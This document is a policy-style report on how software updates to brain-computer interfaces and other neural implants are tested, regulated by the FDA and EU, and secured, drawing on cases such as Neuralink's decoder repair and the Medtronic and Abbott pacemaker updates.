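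Card also gives a reason why some replacements may not go so well. Harrell's words appear on the screen 160 to 240 milliseconds after the decoder receives the signals, so he doesn't steer his speech by continually reacting to the output. Someone controlling a cursor watches it and continually corrects its path, so a new decoder with different timing or speed can disrupt habits that worked with the old one.

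### Neuralink's repair after threads came loose

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, needed a new algorithm because most of his implant's electrodes had stopped working. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the implant on 28 January 2024, according to Vance's *The Merge*. Some of the electrode threads pulled out of his brain in the following weeks. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reported that around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes no longer worked.

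Neuralink (2024) made the recording algorithm more sensitive to signals from groups of neurons, improved the way the software turned those signals into cursor movements, and changed the user interface. The company measured the effect in bits per second, a score that combines how quickly and accurately a user selects targets. Arbaugh's best daily score had risen to about 8, then dropped to about 2 after the threads retracted. After the changes, it climbed back to around 8 and eventually exceeded his first results.

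Software therefore made up for a large loss of hardware, at least on this task. The evidence comes from Neuralink and covers one patient. Neuralink changed several things, so it's unclear from the scores which change mattered most. The scores are also daily bests, which leave out the hours when control was poor.

Arbaugh had little say in how to solve the problem. He asked whether the implant could be removed, fixed or replaced, and Popular Science reports that Neuralink's medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation and gather more information. That choice was defensible, since surgery carries serious risks and the software repair worked. But he couldn't have gotten the repair from anyone else. If Neuralink had moved on to its next patient instead, he would have kept an implant with about 150 working electrodes and a decoder that no longer suited them.

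### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

An adaptive deep brain stimulator adjusts its current according to a stored rule, so its behaviour can change from minute to minute without an update. An update changes the rule itself, for example when a clinician moves the threshold at which the current rises.

The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Its main trial, ADAPT-PD, recruited people whose symptoms were already stable on continuous stimulation and compared their results on adaptive stimulation with their own earlier results. Most met the trial's target for time with good movement and no troublesome involuntary movements. This supports adaptive stimulation for similar patients but is weaker evidence for people who do badly on continuous stimulation. The trial also did not test a model that rewrites its own rules.

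Researchers are now testing more personal rules, mostly in very small groups. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises the phases of walking from brain signals and changes the current as the opposite leg swings forward. Five people with Parkinson's disease used it. In a double-blind crossover trial, in which participants try both treatments without knowing which is which, it reduced falls compared with continuous stimulation and didn't worsen movement in general. Another team used separate settings for walking and for sitting or standing. Three people tried this in everyday surroundings, and their walking and other movement symptoms improved.

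Some experimental systems also automate the choice of rule. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (Johnson, Dosenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes software from Simon Little's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, that selected the most useful brain signal in three patients. The laboratory then introduced an algorithm that chose both the signal and the stimulation settings remotely while patients were at home. The algorithm reduced involuntary movements and let patients move faster in a typing task.

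If such systems reach the market, the clinician's role will change from choosing each setting to choosing the limits within which software may search. This could spare patients many clinic visits. It could also make a bad setting harder to notice, because brain signals vary with sleep and time of day, and a setting that suits a patient in the afternoon may be wrong at night. Researchers haven't settled how an algorithm should account for this variation.

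### An update that helps most users and harms one

Suppose a BCI maker tests a new cursor decoder on 20 users. Nineteen of them gain 0.3 bits per second. The twentieth falls from 3 bits per second to 1. The average change is

(19 × 0.3 − 2) / 20 = +0.185

so the new decoder passes a test based on the average. The woman who lost out had used the old decoder for three years. It tended to overshoot, and she had learned to brake early. The new one doesn't overshoot, so her cursor now stops short of every button.

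Users develop habits suited to their decoder. Harrell first imagined moving a mouse with his right hand, but over time he stopped thinking about his hand and relied on what he called intuition. The user learns what the decoder responds to, while the decoder learns from the signals the user produces. If an engineer replaces the decoder, the user still has the habits learned with the old one.

Whether the maker should install the new decoder for her depends largely on how quickly she can relearn. If she recovers within a few days, the maker has a good argument for installing it, because everyone else benefits and maintaining two decoders takes staff and money. But someone with advanced ALS may tire too quickly to practise. She may also need the cursor to tell a carer that she is in pain, in which case even an afternoon of poor control matters. The gains of the other nineteen don't make up for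 that, and they can use the new decoder without her switching, because each user can in principle run a different one.

An average across patients can hide opposite effects. Fleeting and colleagues describe an analysis in which Michael Fox's team studied three groups of patients with deep brain stimulators, two with Parkinson's disease and one with Alzheimer's. Stimulation connected to a particular memory circuit was associated with cognitive decline in patients under 65 and with improvement in patients over 65. An algorithm that learned a single best target from all patients' results could harm the smaller group.

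The measure of success may also differ from what the user wants. Harrell gradually switched from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently. In tests, this lowered the decoder's accuracy from over 99% to 96.5%, but his speed rose from about 31 to 50 words per minute and he found mouthing less tiring. A maker that judged updates by accuracy alone might have optimised the decoder for a way of speaking he no longer wanted. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026), which describes developing the interface of a speech and cursor BCI with one user, also stresses that users differ in their abilities, preferences and ways of interacting with the system.

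### Testing, notice and a way back

The easiest safeguard is to run the new decoder on the user's stored recordings before installing it. For speech, this would catch many problems, because the words the user was trying to say don't depend much on which decoder is in use. It would miss the problem in the cursor example, because the old recordings contain the user's corrections to the old decoder's cursor movements, and the user would have made different corrections with the new one.

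For a cursor, the user has to try both versions. A good test would alternate between them over several days, preferably without telling her which is running, so that fatigue or her hopes for the new version don't skew the result. The maker should then look at each person's results, including the worst, before the average. If it plans regular model updates under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the regulator authorises in advance, the plan could state how large a drop in any one user's performance would stop the update for that person.

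The test also has to resemble the user's everyday tasks. On day 467, the UC Davis researchers changed the speed settings of Harrell's cursor, and he became better at stopping on small buttons. His scores in the daily calibration game didn't show the improvement, because its targets were large and speed mattered more than precision. For the same reason, the scores could have failed to show a decline.

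Even a careful test can miss something, so the user needs to know when a model has changed. Otherwise, she may blame herself, or fear that her disease has progressed, when the cause is a new decoder. A useful notice would come before the change, describe in plain words what may feel different, and let her choose the day. It makes little sense to ask her about every background adjustment like those Harrell's system made, but the system could keep a dated record of them and warn her if her results fell.

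Users can correct some differences by adjusting settings, without returning to the old model. Harrell could adjust his cursor's speed and click sensitivity, and over 126 days he used, on average, a slower cursor and a more sensitive click than the defaults. Developers interviewed by van Stuijvenberg and colleagues expected cochlear implant users to differ in how much control they want, partly because of what they are used to from their current devices. Some developers favoured automatic selection of what the wearer hears, but one preferred to let users choose, since a wrong guess by the software would hinder them.

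Control over updates helps users only if they can tell when something is wrong. It is obvious when a cursor stops short, but other errors are harder to notice. A developer of a visual implant warned that users may find it hard to learn what AI-processed images leave out, whereas the gaps in a simpler method such as edge detection are easier to notice. Developers of speech BCIs also worried that a language model might produce a fluent sentence the user never meant. Even users who can reject an update might miss these errors, so the maker would have to look for them before release.

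An old decoder may no longer fit the woman's signals, so to restore it the maker would have to refit it to recent data, which means keeping the old training software as well as the old model. A practical solution is to run both decoders for a trial period. The new one controls the cursor while the software keeps recalibrating the old one in the background, so that she can switch back. This requires extra computing power and someone to maintain two versions. The developers in the 2022 interviews counted support for older versions among the difficulties of long-term access, so a maker is unlikely to offer it indefinitely unless required or paid to.

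## Which software changes regulators must approve

In the United States, the maker of an implant on sale needs FDA approval before changing its software in a way that affects safety or effectiveness. Implants in clinical trials fall under separate, partly looser rules. A maker can also ask the FDA to authorise a set of future changes in advance.

### Changing an implant that is on sale

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Few neurological devices are in class I, the lowest, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. Cochlear implants, deep brain stimulators and NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator are in class III, the highest. A class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which the FDA grants only if the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Many class II devices need only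 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

To change an approved class III device, the maker usually files a supplement to its original application. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes the main routes:

| Route | What it is for | Can the maker go ahead before the FDA approves? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new use, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | No |
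| 180-day supplement | A significant change in software, components or design, usually supported by preclinical tests | No |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change that the FDA agrees to review jointly with the maker, for example in a meeting | No |
| Special supplement | Certain labelling and manufacturing changes that make the device safer | Yes, once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
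| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing methods | Yes, after 30 days, unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate |
| Periodic report | A change that doesn't affect safety or effectiveness | Yes |

Software changes that affect safety or effectiveness mostly go through the 180-day or real-time route. The special supplement may sound suited to urgent repairs, but the changes the FDA lists for it concern labelling, quality controls and manufacturing. A maker that found a dangerous fault in a stimulator could therefore add a warning to the manual quickly, while the corrected software would generally have to wait. (Security patches also come under a separate part of the law, section 524B.)

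Two cochlear implant cases show how long approval can take. The FDA received MED-EL's application for MAESTRO System Software 9.0 on 17 February 2022 and approved it through the real-time route 89 days later, according to beudamed's *P000025 S124*, a copy of the FDA's record. Cochlear's Nucleus 8 processor, together with new versions of Custom Sound Pro and the Smart App, went through the 180-day route and took 188 days, based on the dates in beudamed's *P840024 S094*. That application included new hardware, so it is a poor guide to how long a software fix alone would take.

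The maker first judges for itself whether a change affects safety or effectiveness. If it decides the change does not, the FDA may learn of the change only from a later report. A maker that misjudges a new noise filter could therefore release it without any outside review.

Clinicians don't need a supplement to write a new map or raise a stimulation threshold, as long as they stay within the range of settings the FDA approved. As a result, the FDA doesn't individually review many of the updates patients notice most.

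Some implants for small groups of patients reach the US market through a humanitarian device exemption, which requires less evidence of effectiveness. Their makers must follow the same rules for most changes, according to the FDA's guidance on manufacturing changes. The PRIMA retinal implant could come under these rules if Science Corporation used its humanitarian designations to seek an exemption.

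### Changing an implant during a trial

A sponsor needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) to test an unapproved high-risk implant on people. The FDA approves the study plan, and an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, also reviews it. Under the federal regulation *Supplemental applications*, in the eCFR, sponsors generally need FDA approval before changing the plan, with several exceptions.

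One exception lets a sponsor change the device first and notify the FDA within five working days. The change must respond to information from the trial and must not significantly alter the design or the basic principles of operation. The sponsor must have credible evidence for the change, such as laboratory tests or clinical data. In an emergency, the sponsor may depart from the plan to protect a participant's life or physical well-being, and must report the departure within five working days of learning of it.

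A five-day notice could be useful for changes like Neuralink's software repair for Noland Arbaugh, but it is debatable whether a new decoder alters a BCI's "basic principles of operation." Making the same network more sensitive probably doesn't, while replacing a decoder that moves a cursor with one that produces speech probably does, and would also change what the trial is testing.

The regulation fits hardware better than software that changes often. It treats a change as occurring on the day the sponsor distributes the changed device to the investigators, which makes little sense for a decoder that retrains itself in a participant's home. A sponsor can avoid much of this problem by describing the retraining in the original plan, so that each new version follows the plan.

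The FDA has also published non-binding advice specifically on BCIs. *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) covers laboratory and animal testing and the design of early and pivotal trials. It predates the law that lets the FDA approve future changes in advance.

### Approving future changes in advance

Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, effective 29 December 2022. The section lets a device maker submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new supplement or 510(k).

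Section 515C covers many kinds of device, but the FDA's most detailed advice concerns those with learned models. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It replaced the FDA's guidance of December 2024, and the plan has the same three parts in both:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. In the 2024 version, the FDA asked makers to state how often they expect to make changes, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same change.
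- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes pass marks that the maker must fix in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and of all the changes together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining a cursor decoder on more data could qualify, but adding a function that detects depression from the same signals would not. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the current guidance.

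The 2024 guidance also recommended comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan lets a speech decoder lose up to 2 percentage points of accuracy at each update because the new version is faster. If the maker compares each version only with the previous one, five updates could lower accuracy from 95% to 85%. If the maker also compares each version with the original, using the same margin, accuracy could fall no lower than 93%.

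If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the problem, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not release the change. If the maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for devices in the 510(k) and premarket approval pathways, and in the De Novo pathway for new kinds of low- and medium-risk devices. No neural or sensory implant appears to have a publicly disclosed PCCP. The closest recent case is NeuroPace's ECoG Assistant, an AI tool that helps clinicians review brain recordings from the company's epilepsy stimulator. PharmaShots' *NeuroPace Receives the US FDA Approval for ECoG Assistant* reports that the company developed the tool with 124,450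 recordings labelled by epilepsy specialists, but doesn't mention a PCCP. One could still exist, since short announcements often leave them out.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published for comment in January 2025, covers how makers should manage AI-enabled devices throughout their life and what to include in applications.

### One decoder change, with and without a plan

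Suppose the BCI maker from the earlier example has premarket approval for its cursor system and wants to give everyone the new decoder. The decoder helped 19 of its 20 test users but left one woman with much worse control.

Without a PCCP, the maker first decides whether the new decoder affects safety or effectiveness. It does, because users depend on the decoder for every cursor movement. The maker then prepares a supplement, probably a 180-day one, that includes its test results. If the results include each person's score, an FDA reviewer can see the woman's loss and ask what caused it. The reviewer might want more data, or a warning that some users do worse. After approval, the maker signs the software and sends it out.

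With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), most of the FDA's review happens years before the update. In the original application, the maker states that it will retrain the decoder on recordings from more users, up to twice a year, with the same electrodes and the same intended use. It also specifies the test and the pass mark. If a new decoder passes, the maker records the result, updates the labelling and releases the software without the FDA having to review the result first.

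Whether she is protected then depends on pass criteria written before anyone knew how the new decoder would perform. If the plan requires only that the average doesn't fall, the decoder passes. If it also bars the update for any user who loses more than 10%, the other nineteen get the new decoder and she keeps the old one. The FDA's guidance would allow such a rule, because a plan may include changes that differ between patients.

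The maker also has to follow the test in its plan as written. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the measure of what counts as a correct answer) from the one in the plan. It therefore needs a new submission. A BCI maker could easily run into the same problem if its plan measures accuracy with targets on a screen and it later finds it more convenient to use targets inferred from everyday use.

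A good test may be hard to design. The FDA wants makers to use test data kept separate from their training data, generally from several other sites. A company with a few dozen users may not have enough data. In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether users need to interact with the device to evaluate a change. They do for changes to cursor control, so even a planned update may require a small study.

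### Does a model that adapts to its user change?

A decoder that refits itself every morning is hard to regulate under either route. Treating each refit as a regulated change could lead to 365 supplements a year for one user, but exempting every refit would let a maker get approval for a device that then turned into something the FDA had never assessed.

One answer is that the learned values are part of normal operation. On this view, the FDA approves a device together with its method of learning, and new weights are like a new map in a cochlear implant. The comparison works for small corrections, such as cancelling steady cursor drift. It works less well for a network with millions of weights, because an audiologist can check every value in a map, but nobody can tell from the stored weights how a retrained network will behave.

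The FDA says a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover automatic changes to a model, which it also calls continuous learning, and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. But a PCCP is only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, and the FDA gives no general test for when refitting a model to one patient would require one. It advises makers to discuss automatic updates with its reviewers beforehand.

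A workable standard could be based on what the FDA evaluated. If the maker tested the learning method, including the range of values it can reach and the check that rejects bad results, a refit within that range is normal operation of the approved device. A new learning method, a wider range or a weaker check is a change to the device. By this standard, the daily retraining in Casey Harrell's speech system would be normal operation if a future product had approval for it, and the switch to a transformer would be a change, though both would still count as updates.

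Adaptive stimulation is simpler to regulate as long as a clinician sets the threshold, because the device then only follows its approved rule. If software began to choose the threshold, the FDA would need evidence about how it chooses.

### The European rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts active implants, those that run on electricity, in its highest risk class. The maker applies for certification to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. After certification, the maker needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Science Corporation would need this approval for any change to PRIMA's image processing that could affect one of these.

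Implants certified under the older EU rules may stay on sale until the end of 2027 if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. Under EU guidance, changing an algorithm or replacing a user's input with closed-loop control may count as significant, but a bug fix or security patch generally doesn't. Makers of these implants therefore have a reason to postpone improvements until they have certificates under the new rules.

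The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A learned decoder in an implant would count as high-risk if it is a medical device in its own right or a safety component of one, because implants need a notified body's assessment. The maker would have to manage risks and data quality, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. If the decoder keeps recalibrating itself after sale, the maker would also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, as happens when a decoder trains on its own typing errors.

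These duties did not yet apply to implants in December 2026. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The Act also has its own version of a PCCP. If a learning system changes in ways that the maker specified at the first assessment, the change isn't a "substantial modification" and needs no new assessment under the Act. The Medical Device Regulation's requirements for a notified body's approval still apply, so a plan that the FDA has authorised won't necessarily let a maker release the same update in Europe.

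### Does approval already protect the patient?

Someone could argue that patients need no further control over updates because regulators already protect them. The FDA allows a significant change only with reasonable assurance that the device remains safe and effective. Its reviewers have expertise and access to data that patients lack. A patient who refuses an approved update may therefore be refusing one that experts have good reason to think will help her.

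The argument is strong for faults that a patient could never detect, such as a timing error that slowly damages tissue, but weaker for effects on individuals. The FDA assesses a device across the population that will use it. Its guidance asks makers to examine high-risk subgroups and difficult cases, but the woman whose cursor stops short may not belong to any subgroup that anyone thought to test.

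Approval permits a maker to supply a new version of the software. It doesn't require the person with the implant to accept the update, or the maker to keep the old version working. An appendix to the FDA's 2024 guidance lists questions for makers to consider, including whether users will be able to opt out of an update and whether the maker will have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, but a maker could answer no to either.

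Patients have somewhat firmer protection on notice. The FDA can require a maker to notify people if a device doesn't work as intended under its PCCP. It also recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that the device has a PCCP and that updates may alter its performance. But a patient who reads that general statement still won't know when a particular update will change her decoder. European law has a similar gap, since the AI Act's instructions on planned changes are for "deployers", which include hospitals but not people using a system for personal purposes.

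Approval helps patients least with continued support. A maker with an authorised PCCP may decide never to make the improvements it describes, and the FDA wouldn't regard this as a departure from the plan. The rules on supplements apply when a maker wants to change something, and they give a patient no way to demand a repair from a company that no longer wants to support her device.

Makers reasonably complain that case-by-case approval delays useful fixes. Suppose a marketed speech BCI had the bug that researchers at UC Davis fixed in Harrell's retraining software. If the repair needed a supplement and waited 89 days, as MED-EL's software did, someone using the device for 9.5 hours a day would spend about 845 hours speaking through a worse decoder than necessary. Trial participants can sometimes get a repair sooner than paying patients, because a trial sponsor can use the five-day notice.

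This is a good reason to use PCCPs for well-understood changes, and perhaps to create a faster route for software repairs. It is a much weaker reason to deny patients a choice, since one user can keep an old decoder without delaying the new one for anyone else. However, the approval rules don't require the maker to pay for maintaining both decoders.

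## Security of remote updates

An update channel lets a maker repair an implant without surgery, but an attacker who took it over could install harmful software. Closing the channel removes that danger but leaves existing software flaws unrepaired. Most experience with this dilemma comes from pacemakers and defibrillators, whose makers have had to repair security flaws in hundreds of thousands of patients' devices.

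### When Medtronic closed its update network

Clinicians adjust Medtronic's heart implants with a device called a programmer. Two models downloaded new software from the company's worldwide network. The downloads should have gone through a secure private connection, but MedTech Dive explains that the programmers didn't check that they were using it, so a hacker could have sent them malicious software.

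Two outside researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, found the flaws. Medtronic first warned customers in February 2018, according to its security bulletin *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018, later updated). The company closed the network that October, after a further review with the researchers and the FDA showed that an attacker could exploit some of the flaws remotely. Medtronic's representatives then took updates to clinics on secured USB drives until the company announced in January 2020 that the network was open again. Medtronic knew of no attacks or harm to patients.

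Closing the network was reasonable because clinics could still program implants and had another way to get updates. Someone who uses a BCI at home may not have another way. If the maker shut down the only route to her device, she would have to wait for a technician or keep using software with a flaw that attackers might know about by then.

Remote updates can also increase the number of people one attack could hurt. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an implant's short-range radio has to get near each patient, but a compromised update server could reach every device that connects to it, unless the devices check signatures and the attacker lacks the signing key. The FDA's current guidance for device makers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends a separate analysis of attacks that could harm many patients at once. An accidental error in an update can spread just as widely, which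 is a good reason to release updates to a few patients first.

### Abbott's pacemaker update

In August 2017, the FDA announced a firmware update for pacemakers made by Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical). ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the number of affected devices at about 465,000 in the United States and 750,000 in all. The security company MedSec had found that someone near a patient could send the pacemaker unauthorised commands or drain its battery. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, judged that this would take a highly skilled attacker (*Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities*, 2017).

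A clinician could install the update in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode, but the installation could go wrong. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the failure rates the FDA gave doctors and patients, which come from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column of the table applies those rates to all 465,000 US devices.

| What could go wrong | Earlier rate | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
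|---|---|---|
| The update stops partway and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Patients had to weigh these risks against the risk of an attack, although no such attack was known to have happened. For a patient who considered only complete failure, the update would be worth having if it removed a more than 0.003% chance (about 1 in 33,000) of an attack causing equally serious harm. Nobody knew whether the real risk was higher or lower. The FDA now tells manufacturers that they can't estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past incidents and should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a flaw.

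Patients whose hearts depended on the pacemaker for every beat had more to lose from both a failed update and an attack. CISA passed on advice to consider updating their pacemakers where staff could provide temporary pacing and replace the device if necessary. The FDA and Abbott advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution.

Two years later, Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reported on about 406,000 security updates worldwide, including those to defibrillators. Complications followed roughly 130 of them (0.032%), mostly discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 patients needed further surgery. Some defibrillators with an existing hardware fault could not leave backup mode after the update, and Abbott was preparing new programmer software to prevent this. The company's figures suggest that the update was safe for nearly everyone, but it did cause some harm, and there were still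 no known attacks to weigh against that harm.

By September 2019, only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received the update. Abbott left the decision to clinicians, who could decline the update on the device programmer's screen. For a later repair to its defibrillators, Medtronic (2019) instead told patients that their devices would receive the new software automatically at their next clinic visit, and that they should ask their doctor whether this had happened. Automatic installation probably protects more people, but it gives patients no obvious opportunity to weigh the risks.

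The same calculation would give a different result for a neural implant. A cochlear implant that failed during an update would leave its user without sound on that side until a surgeon replaced it, but would rarely endanger the user's life. If a deep brain stimulator failed, severe symptoms could return. To make an informed choice, patients with either device would need failure rates like those the FDA published for the pacemakers.

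### Has anyone attacked a neural implant?

Researchers have been attacking heart implants and insulin pumps in laboratories for well over a decade. *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Telemetry Enabled Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2019) describes experiments in which researchers intercepted private data, sent dangerous commands and showed that an attacker could shorten an implant's battery life.

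Much of the security research on neural implants relies on models instead of tests on products. *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling* (2020) simulates attacks on small brain implants and identifies weak points in their firmware and in the external device that controls recording and stimulation. A simulation can suggest how harmful stimulation might disturb neurons, but not whether an attacker would get past a particular product's defences.

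*Security for Emerging Miniaturized Wireless Biomedical Devices* (2021) assesses a wireless implant that stimulates the brain and records its activity in freely moving rodents. The device was chosen partly because it works like commercial implants, whose proprietary designs couldn't be analysed from public data. This secrecy leaves patients dependent on tests by the maker and the regulator, though it doesn't make a commercial implant unsafe.

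Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, conclude that security research lags well behind the capabilities of brain-computer interfaces. They warn that an attacker could corrupt firmware during manufacture, distribution or a routine update, and recommend that devices accept only signed firmware. Signing would not protect against code altered before the maker signed it, because the implant would accept the altered version as genuine.

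Long-lived implants may also remain in use after their cryptography is no longer secure. Bagley and colleagues warn that a future quantum computer could break encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An attacker could also use one to forge RSA signatures. An implant that will stay in the body for decades therefore needs a safe way to change how it checks signatures.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented malicious attack on a patient's neural implant. The most systematic evidence comes from *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026), which reviews all 18 cybersecurity safety communications that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. None was specifically about a neural implant, and the FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths. Menon calls the incidents breaches, but the communications mostly warn of flaws that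 an attacker could exploit. Several concern components used in many kinds of device, such as Bluetooth software, so some neural implants may have had the same flaws.

An attack could also go unnoticed. If someone raised a patient's stimulation for an afternoon and then restored the old setting, her clinic might blame her symptoms on her disease. The FDA recommends that devices record security events and notify users of unusual behaviour, which would make such an attack easier to recognise. The past record may also be a poor guide to future risk. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

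### A threat model for BCIs

In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) set out how someone might attack a BCI and what makers and regulators should do about it. Their threat model, a structured account of possible attacks, uses a hypothetical average patient with a wireless BCI and sorts attacks by the access they require: physical contact, a direct connection such as a paired phone, a connection to the same local network, or a connection from anywhere in the world. They expect most patients to face opportunistic attackers with little skill, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks.

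Their main proposals are:

- Makers should offer a way to update the BCI without surgery, and the system should check that the file is intact when it downloads, transfers and installs it.
- If an update fails, the BCI should recover automatically and be able to return to a stable version.
- People who only need to read data should have a different login from people who can change settings, and the patient should be able to reset or block a login.
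- Patients should be able to switch off network connections and remove devices they no longer trust.
- The BCI should encrypt data that leaves the brain.

These are sensible defences, but the paper offers weaker evidence that BCIs face a new kind of threat. It lists harmful software updates and unauthorised changes to settings as risks unique to BCIs. However, the Medtronic flaws could have let an attacker put unauthorised software on pacemaker programmers, and the Abbott flaws could have let one change a pacemaker's settings. Schroder and colleagues also cite a 2018 *Wired* article about researchers who put malware on a pacemaker. BCIs differ from pacemakers more in the harm an attack could do. Unlike an attack on a pacemaker, altering a speech decoder could make a patient appear to say things she never meant.

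The paper's evidence on encryption is also dated. Schroder and colleagues cite a table in a 2020 paper on HALO, a new chip design, to report that seven leading BCI products lacked encryption. Four of the seven are research designs, not products. The Neuralink entry describes an early prototype with 3,072 recording channels, whereas Noland Arbaugh's implant had 1,024 electrodes. The table doesn't show whether the BCIs now in trials encrypt their data.

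Limited battery power is a weak reason to leave encryption out of an implant. The HALO design included encryption within its power budget, and *IMDfence* (2020) argues that implants, including neurostimulators, can support strong security and proposes a full security protocol for them. Abbott's pacemakers also provide practical evidence. The older Accent and Anthem models sent patient information by radio without encryption, but CISA found that the Assurity and Allure models did not have this flaw.

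Restoring an earlier stable version of the software may bring back the flaw that the update was meant to fix. Automatic recovery still makes sense when an installation fails, since a working implant with a known flaw is usually better than one that doesn't work. Allowing a free choice of old versions would be riskier, so many devices block it. The maker could keep security repairs separate from new features, so that a patient who disliked a new decoder could return to the old one without losing the repairs.

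Separate logins would limit the damage from a stolen password. For instance, a relative's login could let them check a stimulator's battery but not change its current. But doctors may need to change settings in an emergency when the patient can't approve a login. *IMDfence* includes a method for emergency access that its designers say doesn't weaken security. A BCI maker would need a similar method and a way to tell the patient afterwards who had used emergency access.

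Of these proposals, the connectivity switch would give patients the most direct control. Schroder and colleagues argue that BCIs need a connection only to transfer data or update settings, but in many current systems the decoder runs on an external computer, and the implant has to send it signals continuously. Switching off that link would stop the user from speaking or moving a cursor through the BCI. A useful switch would therefore cut the external computer's internet connection but leave its short-range link to the implant working. The patient would also need a way to operate the switch if the BCI failed or an attacker took over the app.

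There is a precedent for switching off an implant's radio. According to Menon, some of Abbott's defibrillators couldn't accept a security update in 2018, so the company offered an option to disable their radio communication instead. This made sense because the defibrillators could keep treating the heart without it, but a patient with a BCI could lose the benefit of the operation if the implant were permanently disconnected.

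### What section 524B requires

US law already requires some of these protections. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", which the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines as a device that meets all three of these conditions:

- It includes software that the sponsor has validated, installed or authorised.
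- It can connect to the internet.
- It has technological characteristics, also validated, installed or authorised by the sponsor, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The FDA broadly interprets the condition that a cyber device be able to connect to the internet. It counts devices with Bluetooth, a USB port or even a magnetic link between an implant and an external programmer, because they could end up connected to the internet whether or not their makers intended it. A cochlear implant could therefore be a cyber device even though it exchanges data only with a coil on the scalp.

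The sponsor of a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after the device goes on sale. The plan must cover coordinated disclosure, in which the maker and the researchers who find a flaw arrange how and when to make it public. The sponsor must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

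This list is useful because makers often build on other companies' code. In 2019, as Menon recounts, the FDA warned of URGENT/11, a group of flaws in networking software that some medical devices still used after its original vendor had stopped supporting it. A maker with an accurate list can quickly check whether its implant contains such a component.

For patients, the sponsor's most important duty is to provide patches. It must make them available on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The sponsor couldn't wait for its next scheduled release to fix a flaw that let someone raise a stimulator's current to a dangerous level, but it probably could if the problem were an outdated component that posed little immediate danger. Failure to meet the requirements on security processes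 and patches is a prohibited act under US law.

Section 524B requires the sponsor to make patches available, but it doesn't require clinics to install them or the sponsor to provide them for free. It doesn't specify how many days the sponsor has to release a patch or how many years it must keep providing them. It also doesn't exempt patches from approval rules. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* notes that security updates often need no additional review because the FDA considers them routine, but the FDA did approve Abbott's pacemaker update.

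Section 524B may also not cover older implants, because its requirements apply when someone applies to market a device or to change one. The maker of a stimulator approved in 2015 has to meet them if it files a supplement today. The section may never apply if the maker doesn't change the device in a way that needs an application, although the FDA keeps its general powers over safety.

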